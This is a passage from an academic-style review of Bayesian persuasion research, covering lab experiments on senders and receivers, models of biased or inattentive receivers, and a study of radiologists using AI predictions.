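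Whether receivers trust too much depends on the benchmark, however. In an equilibrium with a strongly biased sender, the receiver should ignore him. If real senders are more honest than in equilibrium, some trust is the correct Bayesian response. To show that a receiver is gullible, an experimenter has to compare her beliefs with what senders did, not only with what they would have done in equilibrium.

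In disclosure experiments, by contrast, senders reveal too little. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin gave each sender a number from 1 to 5, which the sender could show truthfully or withhold. The sender earned more the higher the receiver guessed. By the unravelling argument, every sender with a number above 1 should show it, so receivers should infer that a silent sender has a 1. In the experiment, senders with low numbers often stayed silent, and receivers then guessed too high.

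The two behaviours support each other. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.2, a sender with a 1 or a 2 does better by hiding it, and the average hidden number is 1.5. The senders are responding correctly to receivers who are not suspicious enough. Fréchette and colleagues also cite field studies in which unravelling failed for nutrition labels and for restaurants' hygiene grades.

### One game, six versions

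Cheap-talk and disclosure experiments use different games, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the rules or because of other features. Fréchette and colleagues avoid this problem by using the urn game in every treatment. They assigned each of 384 New York University students to one of six versions, which combined three probabilities that a sender's announced scheme was binding (20%, 80% or 100%) with two rules for reports (they could be false, or they had to be true).

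Each participant played 25 paid rounds as either sender or receiver, with a new random partner each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Everyone saw the full result after every round. Receivers gave a guess for each message they might get, which produced more data than recording only the guess that counted. Average earnings were about $37. The main analysis uses the last ten rounds, when players had some experience.

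When reports can be false, the theory predicts that more commitment makes the sender's messages more informative. If his announcement binds only 20% of the time, he will say "red" the other 80% of the time, whatever the colour. He therefore calls at least 80% of blue balls "red", so the receiver's posterior probability of red after hearing "red" is at most $1/(1+1.6)$, or 0.38, and she should guess blue. If the announcement binds 80% of the time, he should announce that he will call 3/8 of blue balls "red". He then calls $0.8 \times 3/8 + 0.2$ of them "red" overall, which is exactly half and leaves her just willing to guess red.

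When reports must be true, more commitment should make them less informative. Without commitment, the sender ends up revealing everything. A committed sender who wants the receiver to guess red can promise to send an empty message for all the red balls and half of the blue ones, and the receiver then guesses red whenever she gets that message.

Fréchette and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess, which is 1 if the guesses are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the colour. They first calculate it with the guesses a perfect Bayesian would have made given how senders actually behaved, which measures the information sent. They then calculate it with the guesses receivers made, which measures the information used.

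| Reports | Announcement binds | Predicted | Information sent | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May be false | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| May be false | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Must be true | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Must be true | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

At 20% commitment, the information sent was 0.00 when reports could be false and 0.90 when they had to be true; the predicted values were 0 and 1. Commitment therefore moved senders in the predicted direction under both rules. But fully committed senders revealed far more when they couldn't lie, although they were predicted to reveal the same amount under either rule.

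### What the senders got wrong

Receivers' mistakes cannot directly explain that gap, because the measure of information sent assumes perfectly Bayesian receivers. The mistakes might have changed what senders found profitable, but that effect explains only about 35% of the gap.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of it to what they call commitment blindness, in which a sender announces whatever he would do if he could not commit. When reports can be false, he announces that he will always say "red", so the receiver learns nothing. When reports must be true, he shows every red ball, so she can always infer the color. The same mistake reduces the information sent under the first rule and increases it under the second.

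They looked for such senders in the versions with 80% commitment, where they could see the same person both announce a scheme and secretly revise it. When reports could be false, about 30% of the observed strategies fit commitment blindness, and another 46% were close to the equilibrium. When reports had to be true, 33% fit commitment blindness and 23% were close to the equilibrium.

The researchers can't say why the blind senders make this mistake. Some may not have understood what commitment was for, and announcing a scheme for both colours is harder than choosing a message for one. Kindness doesn't explain it. In the version with full commitment and possible lies, a sender who always says "red" should earn nothing, while the receiver can earn an average of $1.33 by guessing blue. He could earn more by telling her more. A dislike of lying doesn't explain it either, since a sender who hated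 to lie would send more information when lies were possible, and these senders send less.

Whether senders revealed too little when lies were possible depends on the measure. They did according to the correlation, which counts information only if it would change the guess. Another measure is the difference between a Bayesian's average belief in red when the ball is red and her average belief in red when it is blue. Under full commitment this difference was 0.30, slightly more than the predicted 0.25. The gap between the two rules is large on either measure.

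### What the receivers got wrong

With full commitment, the receiver sees the sender's scheme and does not have to work out the sender's motives, so her task is the same as in a balls-and-urns experiment. Even so, when reports could be false, the correlation fell from 0.34 in what senders sent to 0.22 in what receivers used. When reports had to be true, it fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.68, perhaps because a message that names a colour then proves it, and the receiver has nothing to calculate.

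The errors were fairly systematic. Most receivers guessed red when the correct posterior probability of red was above some threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person, whereas a Bayesian's would always be 1/2. The average response therefore rose gradually with the strength of the evidence instead of jumping at 1/2. The word "red" also made people slightly more likely to guess red, even when the scheme gave it no more weight than another message.

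Because of these errors, a sender gains less than the model predicts from leaving the receiver at exactly 1/2. From the receivers' behaviour, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that when reports can be false, the sender would do best with a correlation of about 0.60 between the ball's colour and his report. He would then call about 37% of blue balls "red", instead of half, and a Bayesian who heard "red" would be 57% sure that the ball was red. He still does better by mixing truth and falsehood than by telling the whole truth, and better by telling the whole truth than by saying nothing useful.

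### In defence of the Bayesian receiver

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main claim is that a sender gains by revealing some of the truth and hiding the rest. The claim holds for these receivers even though they are not Bayesian. It requires only that people guess red more often when the evidence for red is stronger, and most receivers did.

Receivers also took account of the sender's commitment. When an announcement was fully binding, they were more likely to guess red the more strongly the announced scheme supported it. When the announcement was binding only 20% of the time, they largely disregarded it, as they should have. This inference is demanding because the receiver has to see that the sender will go back on his word.

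Random mistakes can produce much of what looks like a failure of the theory. Fréchette and colleagues estimated a model in which both players make such mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more, and senders allow for the receivers' errors. In the model, senders could choose only among four typical schemes taken from the data for each rule. The model fits well, reproducing 70% to 80% of the gap between the rules, but it takes the typical schemes as given and so doesn't explain why senders chose them.

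So the Bayesian model is a reasonable guide to which way the average response will move if the rules change. It is a worse guide to how far the average will move, which determines how many people a given message will mislead. The average also hides how much thresholds vary between receivers. Because of this variation, a sender who addresses a crowd faces a gradual response, but one who could learn a particular receiver's threshold would not.

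### Radiologists with a second opinion

We may not learn much about experts at their own work from students playing for a few dollars. A 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tests professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists gave their probabilities for various conditions with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI system had no stake in the diagnosis, so any failure to use its predictions well was a failure to combine evidence.

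The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Confident predictions tended to improve diagnoses, and uncertain ones tended to make them worse.

Agarwal and his colleagues find that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, which resembles a $\beta$ below 1 for the AI's signal. They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image, which is another case of correlation neglect. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would each multiply them by 3. The probability of pneumonia is then 69% if the two are independent, but 43% if the AI's prediction reflects only what she had already seen.

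The errors partly offset each other when the radiologist and the AI agree, so correcting only one of them could make a diagnosis worse. The paper concludes that unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, it is usually better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist read it with the AI's help. AI tools have improved since the experiment, but a more accurate prediction only helps a radiologist who knows how much of it is new information to her.

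### What a stated prior leaves out

In all the urn experiments, the experimenter supplies the prior and makes it true. The contents of the bags are also known, so a participant who says 60% when the answer is 70% has made a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people bring their own priors. If a voter barely changes her mind after a new poll, an observer can't tell from that alone whether she is under-inferring, doubts the pollster, or had good reasons for her earlier view that the observer doesn't know about. The radiology experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers could estimate how informative the AI's predictions were, but doing so requires many cases with a trusted diagnosis for each.

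The test of movement against uncertainty doesn't need a stated prior, but it requires a long record of someone's probabilities for events that are eventually settled. It detects errors on average, and can't identify which of her beliefs was wrong or measure her response to a single message.

Most of these tasks also make it obvious which way the evidence points. A spade always favours the green deck. Advice from someone with a motive can point either way, since a salesman's praise might be a good sign or a bad one. Augenblick and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover such cases, and they expect people who can't tell which way the news points to stay near their priors.

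Feedback is another difference. The students who learned to discount weak commitments had played at least 15 rounds and saw the colour of the ball after each one, whereas a customer may buy one pension in her life and find out 30 years later whether the advice was good. People also care whether their party is corrupt or their illness is serious. Experiments that use coloured balls deliberately remove such feelings, so they cannot show how much those feelings distort the way people read evidence.

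## What changes when the receiver updates with a known bias?

The prosecutor's limit of 60 convictions, and the guarantee that the judge doesn't lose by listening, both assume a Bayesian judge. Suppose instead that she makes one of the mistakes found in the experiments, and that the prosecutor knows which. Her mistake doesn't necessarily help him. A judge who never changes her mind reasons much worse than a Bayesian, but he can't influence her.

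*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) gives a method for working out who gains from a particular bias. As in the original model, the sender commits to a scheme. He knows the receiver's bias and makes no mistakes himself.

### Writing a bias as a function

For many biases, the receiver's belief after a message depends only on her prior and on what the correct posterior would have been. De Clippel and Zhang represent such a bias with a distortion function, where $D_{\mu_0}(\nu)$ is the belief she forms when her prior is $\mu_0$ and the correct posterior is $\nu$. She doesn't need to work out $\nu$ herself, since the function only describes the belief she ends up with.

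A conservative receiver stops part of the way between her prior and the correct posterior:

$$D_{\mu_0}(\nu) = \chi\mu_0 + (1-\chi)\nu.$$

Grether's rule, with its exponents $\alpha$ on the prior odds and $\beta$ on the evidence, also gives a distortion function. With two states, it is

$$\frac{D_{\mu_0}(\nu)}{1-D_{\mu_0}(\nu)} = \left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}\right)^{\alpha-\beta}.$$

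The sender's problem then changes very little. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, because they depend on how often he sends each message in each state and not on how she reads it. Only the payoff graph needs redrawing. At each correct posterior $\nu$, he now plots his payoff from the action she takes when she believes $D_{\mu_0}(\nu)$. The concave curve over this new graph shows the most he can get from a message, just as it did before. (If he is unsure which bias she has, he can plot his average payoff over the possibilities.)

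### Two biased judges

In the prosecutor example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if the updated probability is at least 0.5. The figures below for the two biased judges were calculated for this report using de Clippel and Zhang's method and are not results from their paper.

A conservative judge with $\chi = 1/2$ moves halfway from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior, so she reaches 0.5 only when the evidence justifies a belief of 0.7. The step in the prosecutor's payoff graph therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.7, and the line from the origin to the top of the step has a height of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, at the prior. Out of every 100 defendants, his best tests incriminate all 30 guilty ones but only about 13 innocent ones.

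Another judge neglects base rates ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$). She weighs the evidence correctly but replaces the prior odds of guilt, 3/7, with their square root, about 0.65. She reaches even odds after a test result that is 1.53 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, whereas a Bayesian would need a ratio of 2.33. The prosecutor can therefore incriminate about 65% of the innocent defendants along with all the guilty ones.

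| Judge | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Conservative | 0.70 | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| Neglects base rates | 0.40 | 76 | 46 | 54 |

With no investigation, each judge would acquit everyone and be right 70 times. The judge who neglects base rates therefore does worse by listening. The no-harm guarantee fails for her because it requires posteriors that average to the prior of 0.3, and hers average 0.38. She thinks each conviction has an even chance of being right, but only 30 of the 76 people she convicts are guilty, so her belief is false even by the strict standard of Kartik and his co-authors.

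The guarantee does hold for a conservative receiver, whatever decision she faces. Suppose a message makes her switch from her default action to another. The expected gain from switching is linear in her belief. It can't be positive at her prior, where the default is best, and it can't be negative at her new belief, where she chooses to switch. The correct posterior lies further from her prior in the same direction, so the expected gain can't be negative there either.

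But conservatism isn't a good way to read evidence in general. If a neutral laboratory's result justified a belief of 0.6, the conservative judge would stop at 0.45, acquit, and be wrong 60% of the time. She does well against the prosecutor because he has to give her better evidence to get a conviction. If she moved just two sevenths of the way, only proof would make her convict, so he would supply it and all her verdicts would be correct, as if she had committed to acquit unless certain of guilt. If she moved any less, even proof would not persuade her, so he would have no reason to investigate and she would be back to 70 correct verdicts.

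### A buyer who expects the worst

De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern for a buyer who is biased against a product. To put numbers on their example, suppose the product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer can get 0.6 by spending her money elsewhere. The seller does best by telling her only whether the quality is above some cutoff.

For a Bayesian buyer the cutoff is 0.2, because the average quality above 0.2 is 0.6. She buys far too often and gets 0.6 on average, the same as she would get without the sender.

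Now suppose that her belief is always halfway between the correct posterior and a pessimistic view in which the average quality is 0.4. She will buy only if the evidence justifies an average of at least 0.8, so the seller has to raise the cutoff to 0.6. She then buys exactly when the product is better than the alternative, and she gets 0.68 on average, the most that any buyer could get. De Clippel and Zhang offer the example in response to Sobel's suggestion that biases that do people no harm might survive evolution.

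A favourable bias costs the buyer money. If it pulls her estimate of average quality towards 0.8, the seller can get her to buy every time by sending a message with no information in it. The message moves her estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, halfway to 0.8, but the average quality of what she buys is still 0.5. If he had sent nothing, her estimate would have stayed at 0.5 and she would not have bought. A Bayesian would respond the same way to an empty message as to no message, but a biased receiver may treat an empty message as a reason to think again.

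A simple test from Kamenica and Gentzkow still works if an empty message leaves the receiver's belief unchanged, her distortion function is continuous, and she has finitely many actions. At almost every prior, the sender can gain from persuasion exactly when there is some news he would want to share if he had it.

### Which biases fit

A bias has a distortion function if two messages with the same likelihood ratios always leave the receiver with the same belief. That belief can't depend on the message's wording or on the other messages the sender might have sent. Multiplying the message's probability by the same factor in every state can't change it either.

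Conservatism, Grether's rule and a pull towards some fixed belief all pass this test. So do some forms of motivated reasoning, in which the receiver trades off accuracy against the comfort of a belief she likes. A Bayesian receiver with a wrong prior, the case Alonso and Câmara study, also passes. The sender's problem then has the same form as one with a biased receiver who shares his prior.

When a receiver neglects correlation, her posterior is not a function of the correct one, because she can reach different posteriors in cases where the correct posterior is the same. Suppose she starts at even odds and reads two independent reports, each twice as likely in the good state as in the bad one. She correctly concludes that the odds of the good state are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Now suppose the sender instead gives her two copies of a single report that is four times as likely in the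 good state. The correct probability is still 0.8, but she treats the copies as independent and arrives at odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

The method also doesn't cover people who sometimes misread an unwelcome message as a welcome one, which is how Rabin and Schrag modelled confirmation bias. The same correct posterior can lead such a receiver to either of two beliefs, depending on whether she misreads the message.

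### No bias is always good for the sender

The prosecutor would prefer the judge who neglects base rates to the Bayesian judge, and the Bayesian to the conservative one. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no such ordering holds across all decisions. For any two different biases whose distortion functions are one-to-one, so that different correct posteriors always lead to different beliefs, there is a problem in which the sender prefers a receiver with the first bias and another in which the sender prefers a receiver with the second. This result also covers Bayes' rule, which is the case of no distortion.

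This is roughly because a sender may care about the truth as well as what the receiver believes. If two biases produce different beliefs from the same evidence, each allows a combination of truth and belief that the other rules out, and some sender will want that combination.

De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 working paper has an example in which a conservative receiver is better for the sender. A manager is deciding whether to pursue a new venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. Abe earns 1 if he runs the venture in good conditions, loses 2 if he runs it in bad ones, and gets nothing if the manager doesn't pick him. Bob would make both profits and losses larger, so the manager prefers him once she is more than 80% sure that conditions are good. Abe gathers the evidence, and he wants her to be confident enough to pursue the venture but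 not so confident that she picks Bob.

If the receiver is Bayesian, the sender's best scheme brings her belief that conditions are good to exactly 80% in five cases out of eight, and he expects to earn 0.25. If she moves only nine tenths of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he can show her evidence that justifies 83%, and she still stops at 80%. He then runs the venture in three cases out of five, but conditions are good more often when he does, so he expects to earn 0.30.

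A sender who cares only about what the receiver does always does at least as well with a less conservative receiver.

### When "buy" is not enough

A sender facing a Bayesian receiver never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If several messages would lead her to buy, he can replace them all with a single message, "buy". Her belief after hearing it is an average of the beliefs that the separate messages would have produced, and since buying was best at each of those beliefs, it is still best at their average.

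When the receiver is biased, the reasons a sender gives may matter. In a constructed example, a fund is equally likely to be bad, good because its fees are low, or good because its manager is skilled. The customer buys if she thinks the chance that it is bad is at most 1 in 4. The salesman gives the true reason when the fund is good, and picks one of the two reasons at random when it is bad. A Bayesian customer who hears "low fees" still thinks the fund has a 1 in 3 chance of being bad, so she doesn't buy.

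A customer who over-infers, with $\beta = 2$, squares the likelihood ratio. The salesman is twice as likely to say "low fees" about a low-fee fund as about a bad one, but she updates as if he were four times as likely. Her probability that the fund is bad falls to 1 in 5, and she buys. She would also buy if she heard "skilled manager", so the salesman sells to her every time. But if he replaced both reasons with "buy", she would hear the same word about every fund, learn nothing, and refuse.

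De Clippel and Zhang show that, with three or more states and a one-to-one distortion function, plain recommendations are enough only if the function maps straight lines to straight lines. Conservatism does this, as does base-rate neglect with $\beta=1$, but Grether's rule doesn't for any other value of $\beta$. Even when recommendations aren't enough, the sender never needs more messages than there are states.

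Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, also find that misjudging the evidence changes the sender's best scheme more deeply than misjudging the prior. In their model, one function distorts the prior and another distorts the evidence. The first has no qualitative effect on the best scheme, but the curvature of the second affects which states the sender reveals in full. The judge who neglects base rates fits this pattern, because the prosecutor incriminates more innocent people than he would with a Bayesian judge but uses a scheme of the same form.

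### Releasing the evidence in steps

A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whether evidence reaches her all at once or in stages, so a sender gains nothing by spreading it out. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that spreading it out often helps the sender if the receiver is biased and treats her latest belief as the prior for the next message.

In the example of the conservative judge, the prosecutor's best single investigation clears about 57 of every 100 defendants, all of them innocent. The judge moves only halfway from 30% to 0, so she still gives each of them a 15% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor can therefore order another test for these people, which would incriminate anyone guilty and incriminates about 3% of the innocent. If the judge applied Bayes' rule from 15%, an incriminating result would raise her belief to 85%. She moves only halfway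 there, to 50%, and convicts. The second test adds about two convictions per 100 defendants, all of innocent people, and raises the average total from 42.9 to 44.6.

Azrieli and Das assume that the receiver never rules out any state, and that repeating the same evidence often enough would convince her. They consider games like the prosecutor's, with two actions and a sender who always wants the same one. Extra steps help the sender in every such game if and only if, under every scheme, the receiver's prior lies within the range of beliefs that the scheme might give her. In that case, at least one message must leave her choosing her default action, and he can start again from there.

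Giving information in steps can also help the receiver. Suppose the conservative judge convicted only if she were at least 90% sure of guilt. A single proof of guilt would raise her belief from 30% to 65%, so she would acquit. Hearing the proof again would raise it to 82.5%, and a third hearing would raise it to 91%. A prosecutor who repeated his proofs would get 30 convictions, all of them correct, whereas no single report could get him any. For the same reason, a doctor who cares only about his patient's interests may have to tell her the same thing several times.

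Repetition can help the sender only to a limited extent. In another of Azrieli and Das's examples, an investor starts at even odds, moves halfway to the Bayesian belief after each message, and invests a share equal to her probability that a project is good. The sender wants to maximize that share. With a single message, her average share is 0.5 whatever he reveals. If he reveals the truth, then repeats it once only when the news is good, she ends at 7/8 for good projects and 1/4 for bad ones, an average of 0.5625. Repeating the good news indefinitely raises the average towards 0.625, and a more elaborate scheme brings it close to 0.635. No scheme can exceed 0.75, because the share can't exceed 1 for good projects or average more than 0.5 for bad ones. The limit for bad projects holds because neither a Bayesian's nor a conservative's belief that a bad project is good can rise on average.

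### Blank reports

The judge who neglects base rates is far more vulnerable to extra steps. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, points out that the sender can begin by telling her nothing. Each time she updates, she discounts her prior again, so even an empty message moves her towards 50%. With $\alpha=0.5$, a blank report takes her from 30% to about 40%, and another takes her to about 45%. If the prosecutor presents his real evidence after that, he needs less of it:

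| Blank reports first | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 54 |
| 1 | 87 | 43 |
| 2 | 93 | 37 |
| 3 | 96 | 34 |

With enough blank reports, the prosecutor can get almost everyone convicted. Kobayashi calls such outcomes unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different updating rule. A real judge seems very unlikely to abandon the base rate because of blank reports. The result seems to reflect the repeated use of Grether's rule more than how judges reason.

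Kobayashi's main theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, timing never matters exactly when the bias is what Cripps called divisible, meaning that the receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes two signals together or one after the other. Grether's rule has this property only when $\alpha=1$. In that case the receiver may under-infer or over-infer, but she raises each likelihood ratio to the power $\beta$, which gives the same result whether she multiplies the ratios before or after. If she instead neglects base rates, she treats yesterday's evidence as part of today's prior and discounts it along with the rest of the prior.

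The theorem requires that proof of a state lead all receivers to the same belief, whatever their priors, but a conservative receiver's belief still depends on her prior. Kobayashi covers this case separately and shows that in some problems the sender does strictly better in two steps than in one.

All these gains depend on how the receiver handles a sequence of messages. If she processes every message correctly and applies her bias only once, at the end, the sender gains nothing by persuading her in steps. If her bias always pulls her towards her original prior instead of her latest belief, even endless repetition may not convince her. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Sarnoff in which many participants' latest belief was not enough to predict how they would update next. So their model, in which the receiver treats her latest belief as her new prior, doesn't fit everyone.

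### A receiver who counts copies

A sender can gain much more from correlation neglect. If the prosecutor presents one finding as two reports and the judge treats them as independent, he can get 76 convictions, the same number as from the judge who neglects base rates. With ten copies he can get 94. In a 2018 draft on persuasion with correlation neglect, Levy and colleagues show that full copying is the sender's best strategy when payoffs are binary, as the prosecutor's are.

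The published version, *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022), has a stronger result. In each state, a sender with enough signals can bring the receiver close to any belief he chooses, with probability close to 1. He can therefore get as close as he likes to his ideal outcome, even if he wants her to be wrong every time.

In their example, a sender wants an investor to buy a share before it falls and sell it before it rises. The share is equally likely to rise or fall. The investor buys if she thinks the probability of a rise is at least 2/3, sells if she thinks it is at most 1/3, and otherwise does nothing. With one report, the sender can fool her at most a third of the time.

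Copying helps him a little. Two copies of a weaker report raise the figure to 41%, but no number of copies can bring it to 50%, because a report that makes a rise look likely has to appear more often before rises than before falls.

To do better, he has to make his reports disagree. Suppose he uses three, each of which is right two thirds of the time. Before a rise, all three reports are "rise" half the time, and the other half, two are "fall" and one is "rise". Each report taken alone is still right two thirds of the time. When the investor sees two reports of "fall" and one of "rise", she cancels the "rise" against one "fall", puts the chance of a rise at 1/3, and sells. If he does the reverse before a fall, he fools her half the time overall.

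With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, the sender fools the receiver two thirds of the time. Before a rise, all ten reports say "rise" in one case out of three, and otherwise six say "fall" and four say "rise". The weaker each report is, the more freely he can combine it with others that contradict it. Because she multiplies the reports' likelihoods together, a small majority among many weak reports can still change her belief a lot.

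Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case. The sender can commit to any pattern of correlation and use as many reports as he wants, and the investor understands how reliable each report is but suspects no connection between them. The schemes with three and ten reports would fail completely against an investor who knew how the sender combined his reports and allowed for it, as some of Enke and Zimmermann's participants did. The combination of two "falls" and one "rise" appears only before the share rises, and every other combination also appears in only one state, so she would always know what the share was going to do.

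## What changes when the receiver does not read everything?

The biased judges misread the prosecutor's evidence, but they looked at all of it. A customer who gets a 60-page document about a fund may read only five pages. The effect on her beliefs depends on whether she accounts for the pages she skipped.

Suppose half of all funds charge an exit fee. Funds that charge it always disclose it in their documents, but an investor reading them notices it only one time in four. Of 80 funds, 40 charge the fee, and she notices ten of them. Of the 70 funds where she sees no fee, 30 charge one. When she sees no fee, she puts the probability of one at 3/7 if she knows how often she misses it, but at zero if she thinks she would have noticed it.

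Economists call the first reader rationally inattentive if she also chose how much to read by weighing the effort against the benefit. The second is a misspecified receiver because her model of her own reading is wrong.

### Making a report worth reading

Under the prosecutor's best scheme, the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without reading his reports. If reading them takes any effort, she ignores them and acquits everyone, so his convictions fall from 60 out of 100 to zero.

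The prosecutor therefore has to make the reports useful enough for the judge to read. (The figures in this example are this report's own arithmetic.) Suppose the effort of reading is as bad for her as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. She will read only if doing so raises her accuracy from 70% to at least 75%, so he can incriminate at most 25 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, which gives him 55 convictions. The judge's net payoff is still 70, because the 5-point gain in accuracy only offsets the effort of reading.

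With each further point of cost, one fewer innocent defendant is convicted, until at 30 points the prosecutor has to reveal everything. Above 30 points, no report is worth reading and the judge acquits everyone.

The judge does better if she can read some of the reports and skip others. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara 2024), the receiver chooses the probability that she sees the sender's message, and a higher probability takes more effort. Suppose that the effort of reading a share $e$ of the reports lowers the judge's payoff by $5e^2$ points. Reading them all still lowers it by 5, but the last few reports lower it by twice the average, so she reads them all only if doing so adds at least 10 points of accuracy. The prosecutor does best to make the reports just informative enough to add those 10 points. He gets 50 convictions, and she ends up 5 points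 better off than if reading took no effort.

The prosecutor may not know how hard the judge finds it to read. If reading costs half of all judges 5 points and the rest 20, he does best to write a report that both groups will read. This gets him 40 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 27.5 if only the first group reads. The judges who read easily then get much better reports than they would if all judges were like them. If only one judge in ten finds reading hard, he writes only for the others.

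If the sender offered each kind of judge her own report, those who read easily would also choose the more informative one. Dall'Ara proves that in general a menu of reports achieves nothing that a single report can't. Dall'Ara also finds that the sender reveals more when reading takes a little effort than when it takes none, at least among schemes that report bad states exactly and lump the good ones together.

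### When even a friend should leave things out

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows why a sender who shares the receiver's aims can be wrong to tell her everything and let her skip what she likes. In its example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam on which each answer is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can write any number $a$ from −1 to 1, and she loses $(a-\theta)^2$ marks if the answer is $\theta$. The effort of learning reduces her payoff by $\kappa$ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after the lesson. The teacher cares about the student's marks but not her effort.

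These figures, worked out from their formulas, assume that the three answers are equally likely:

| Attention cost $\kappa$ | The teacher's best lesson | Average marks lost | Marks lost if he teaches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Teach everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Present 21% of the true and false answers as uncertain | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | Present every uncertain answer as true | 0.17 | 0.22 |
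| 2.5 | Nothing helps | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the cost is 0.8 and the teacher covers everything, the student learns to tell true from false but not to pick out the uncertain cases, and she writes 2/3 or −2/3 for every question. If the teacher moves some true and false answers into the uncertain pile, she can no longer tell those answers apart, so this shortcut benefits her less. Learning all three piles then becomes only just worthwhile.

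At higher costs, the loss from so many mislabelled answers becomes too large, and the teacher switches to exaggerating. The student then makes more mistakes, but smaller ones, because she knows that "true" now covers some uncertain answers and so writes only 1/2.

The lesson improves the student's marks but leaves her worse off once her effort is counted. At a cost of 0.8, her lost marks and effort total 0.50, compared with 0.40 if the teacher covers everything. A sender who gave her effort the same weight she does would never withhold anything in this model.

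*Attention Management* (2020), an earlier paper by the same economists, proves that full information is sure to be best for the receiver's decision only if there is a single issue to learn about. The courtroom example has only two states, so any attention the judge gives goes to the one question that matters. An investigator who wanted only correct verdicts should therefore give the judge full information.

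### What to tell a busy boss

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study a receiver who must choose between two actions, such as approving or rejecting a project. Reading takes her more effort the more her impression of the message reduces her uncertainty about it. She can read as carefully as she likes, but perfect accuracy is never worth the effort, so she sometimes misreads even a plain message.

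They find that a sender who shares the receiver's aims should give her full details when the stakes are low. When the stakes are medium or high, he should group cases together and tell her only what to do. This seems backwards, since she most needs to get the big decisions right.

A small example, again this report's own arithmetic, shows why it works. Approving a project gains or loses the firm either 3 or 7, and the four cases are equally likely. If a unit of information costs the boss 1 (the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits), then with an amount $s$ at stake she makes the wrong choice with probability

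$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}.$$

With full details, she gets 4.7% of the medium projects wrong and only 0.1% of the large ones, for an average loss of 0.074. If the memo says only "approve" or "reject", she doesn't know a project's size, so she treats every project as worth 5. She then gets 0.7% of them wrong, and the average loss falls to 0.033. She was already so careful with the large projects that taking a little less care adds almost nothing to the loss, while taking more care with the medium ones prevents many errors.

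Lumping projects together does not help when the projects are small. If the stakes are 1 and 4, it raises the loss from 0.170 to 0.190, because it draws the receiver's attention to projects that hardly matter.

This advice depends on why the boss's attention is limited. In a 2019 presentation of the same work, Bloedel and Segal point out that if she has a fixed amount of attention and using it takes no effort, a friendly sender should always disclose everything. Withholding detail helps only if it makes her more attentive overall.

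The sender must also be able to commit. Otherwise, even though he and the receiver want the same thing, he will exaggerate the stakes to make her concentrate, and she will learn not to believe him. At most, he can then tell her truthfully whether to approve.

### Detail as a distraction

Bloedel and Segal find that when there are just two states, a seller who wants only a sale reveals more than he would to a fully attentive buyer, as the prosecutor did. When quality can take a range of values, he may also describe in great detail the products she shouldn't buy, so that she makes more mistakes.

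Suppose half of the seller's products are worth 3 more than their price, a quarter are worth 1 less and a quarter are worth 5 less. Processing information takes the buyer as much effort as it took the boss. If the seller labels each product "good" or "bad", she buys 4.7% of the bad ones, and he makes a sale half the time. If he also says how bad the bad ones are, she is less careful about the slightly overpriced ones and buys 32% of them. She still buys hardly any of the worst, and he makes a sale 56% of the time.

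The details do not harm her. Her purchase is worth almost the same to her on average (1.35, down from 1.36), and she spends less effort choosing it. In this model, extra information can't make her worse off overall, because ignoring it takes no effort.

That last assumption is hard to accept for a 60-page document, since a reader has to look at a page to find out that it doesn't matter. Bloedel notes in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that with other attention costs, a sender may gain by making his language simpler or more complicated without changing the information.

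Whether a sender wants to be hard to read depends on what the receiver does if she doesn't read. Suppose the law makes a prosecutor give the judge a complete file, but he can pad it. If 30% of defendants are guilty, a judge who doesn't read acquits everyone, so he keeps the file short. If 70% are guilty, a judge who doesn't read convicts everyone and is right 70% of the time. Reading would make all her verdicts correct, a gain of 30 percentage points. If he pads the file until reading takes more effort than that gain is worth to her, she convicts every defendant, even though the file is complete.

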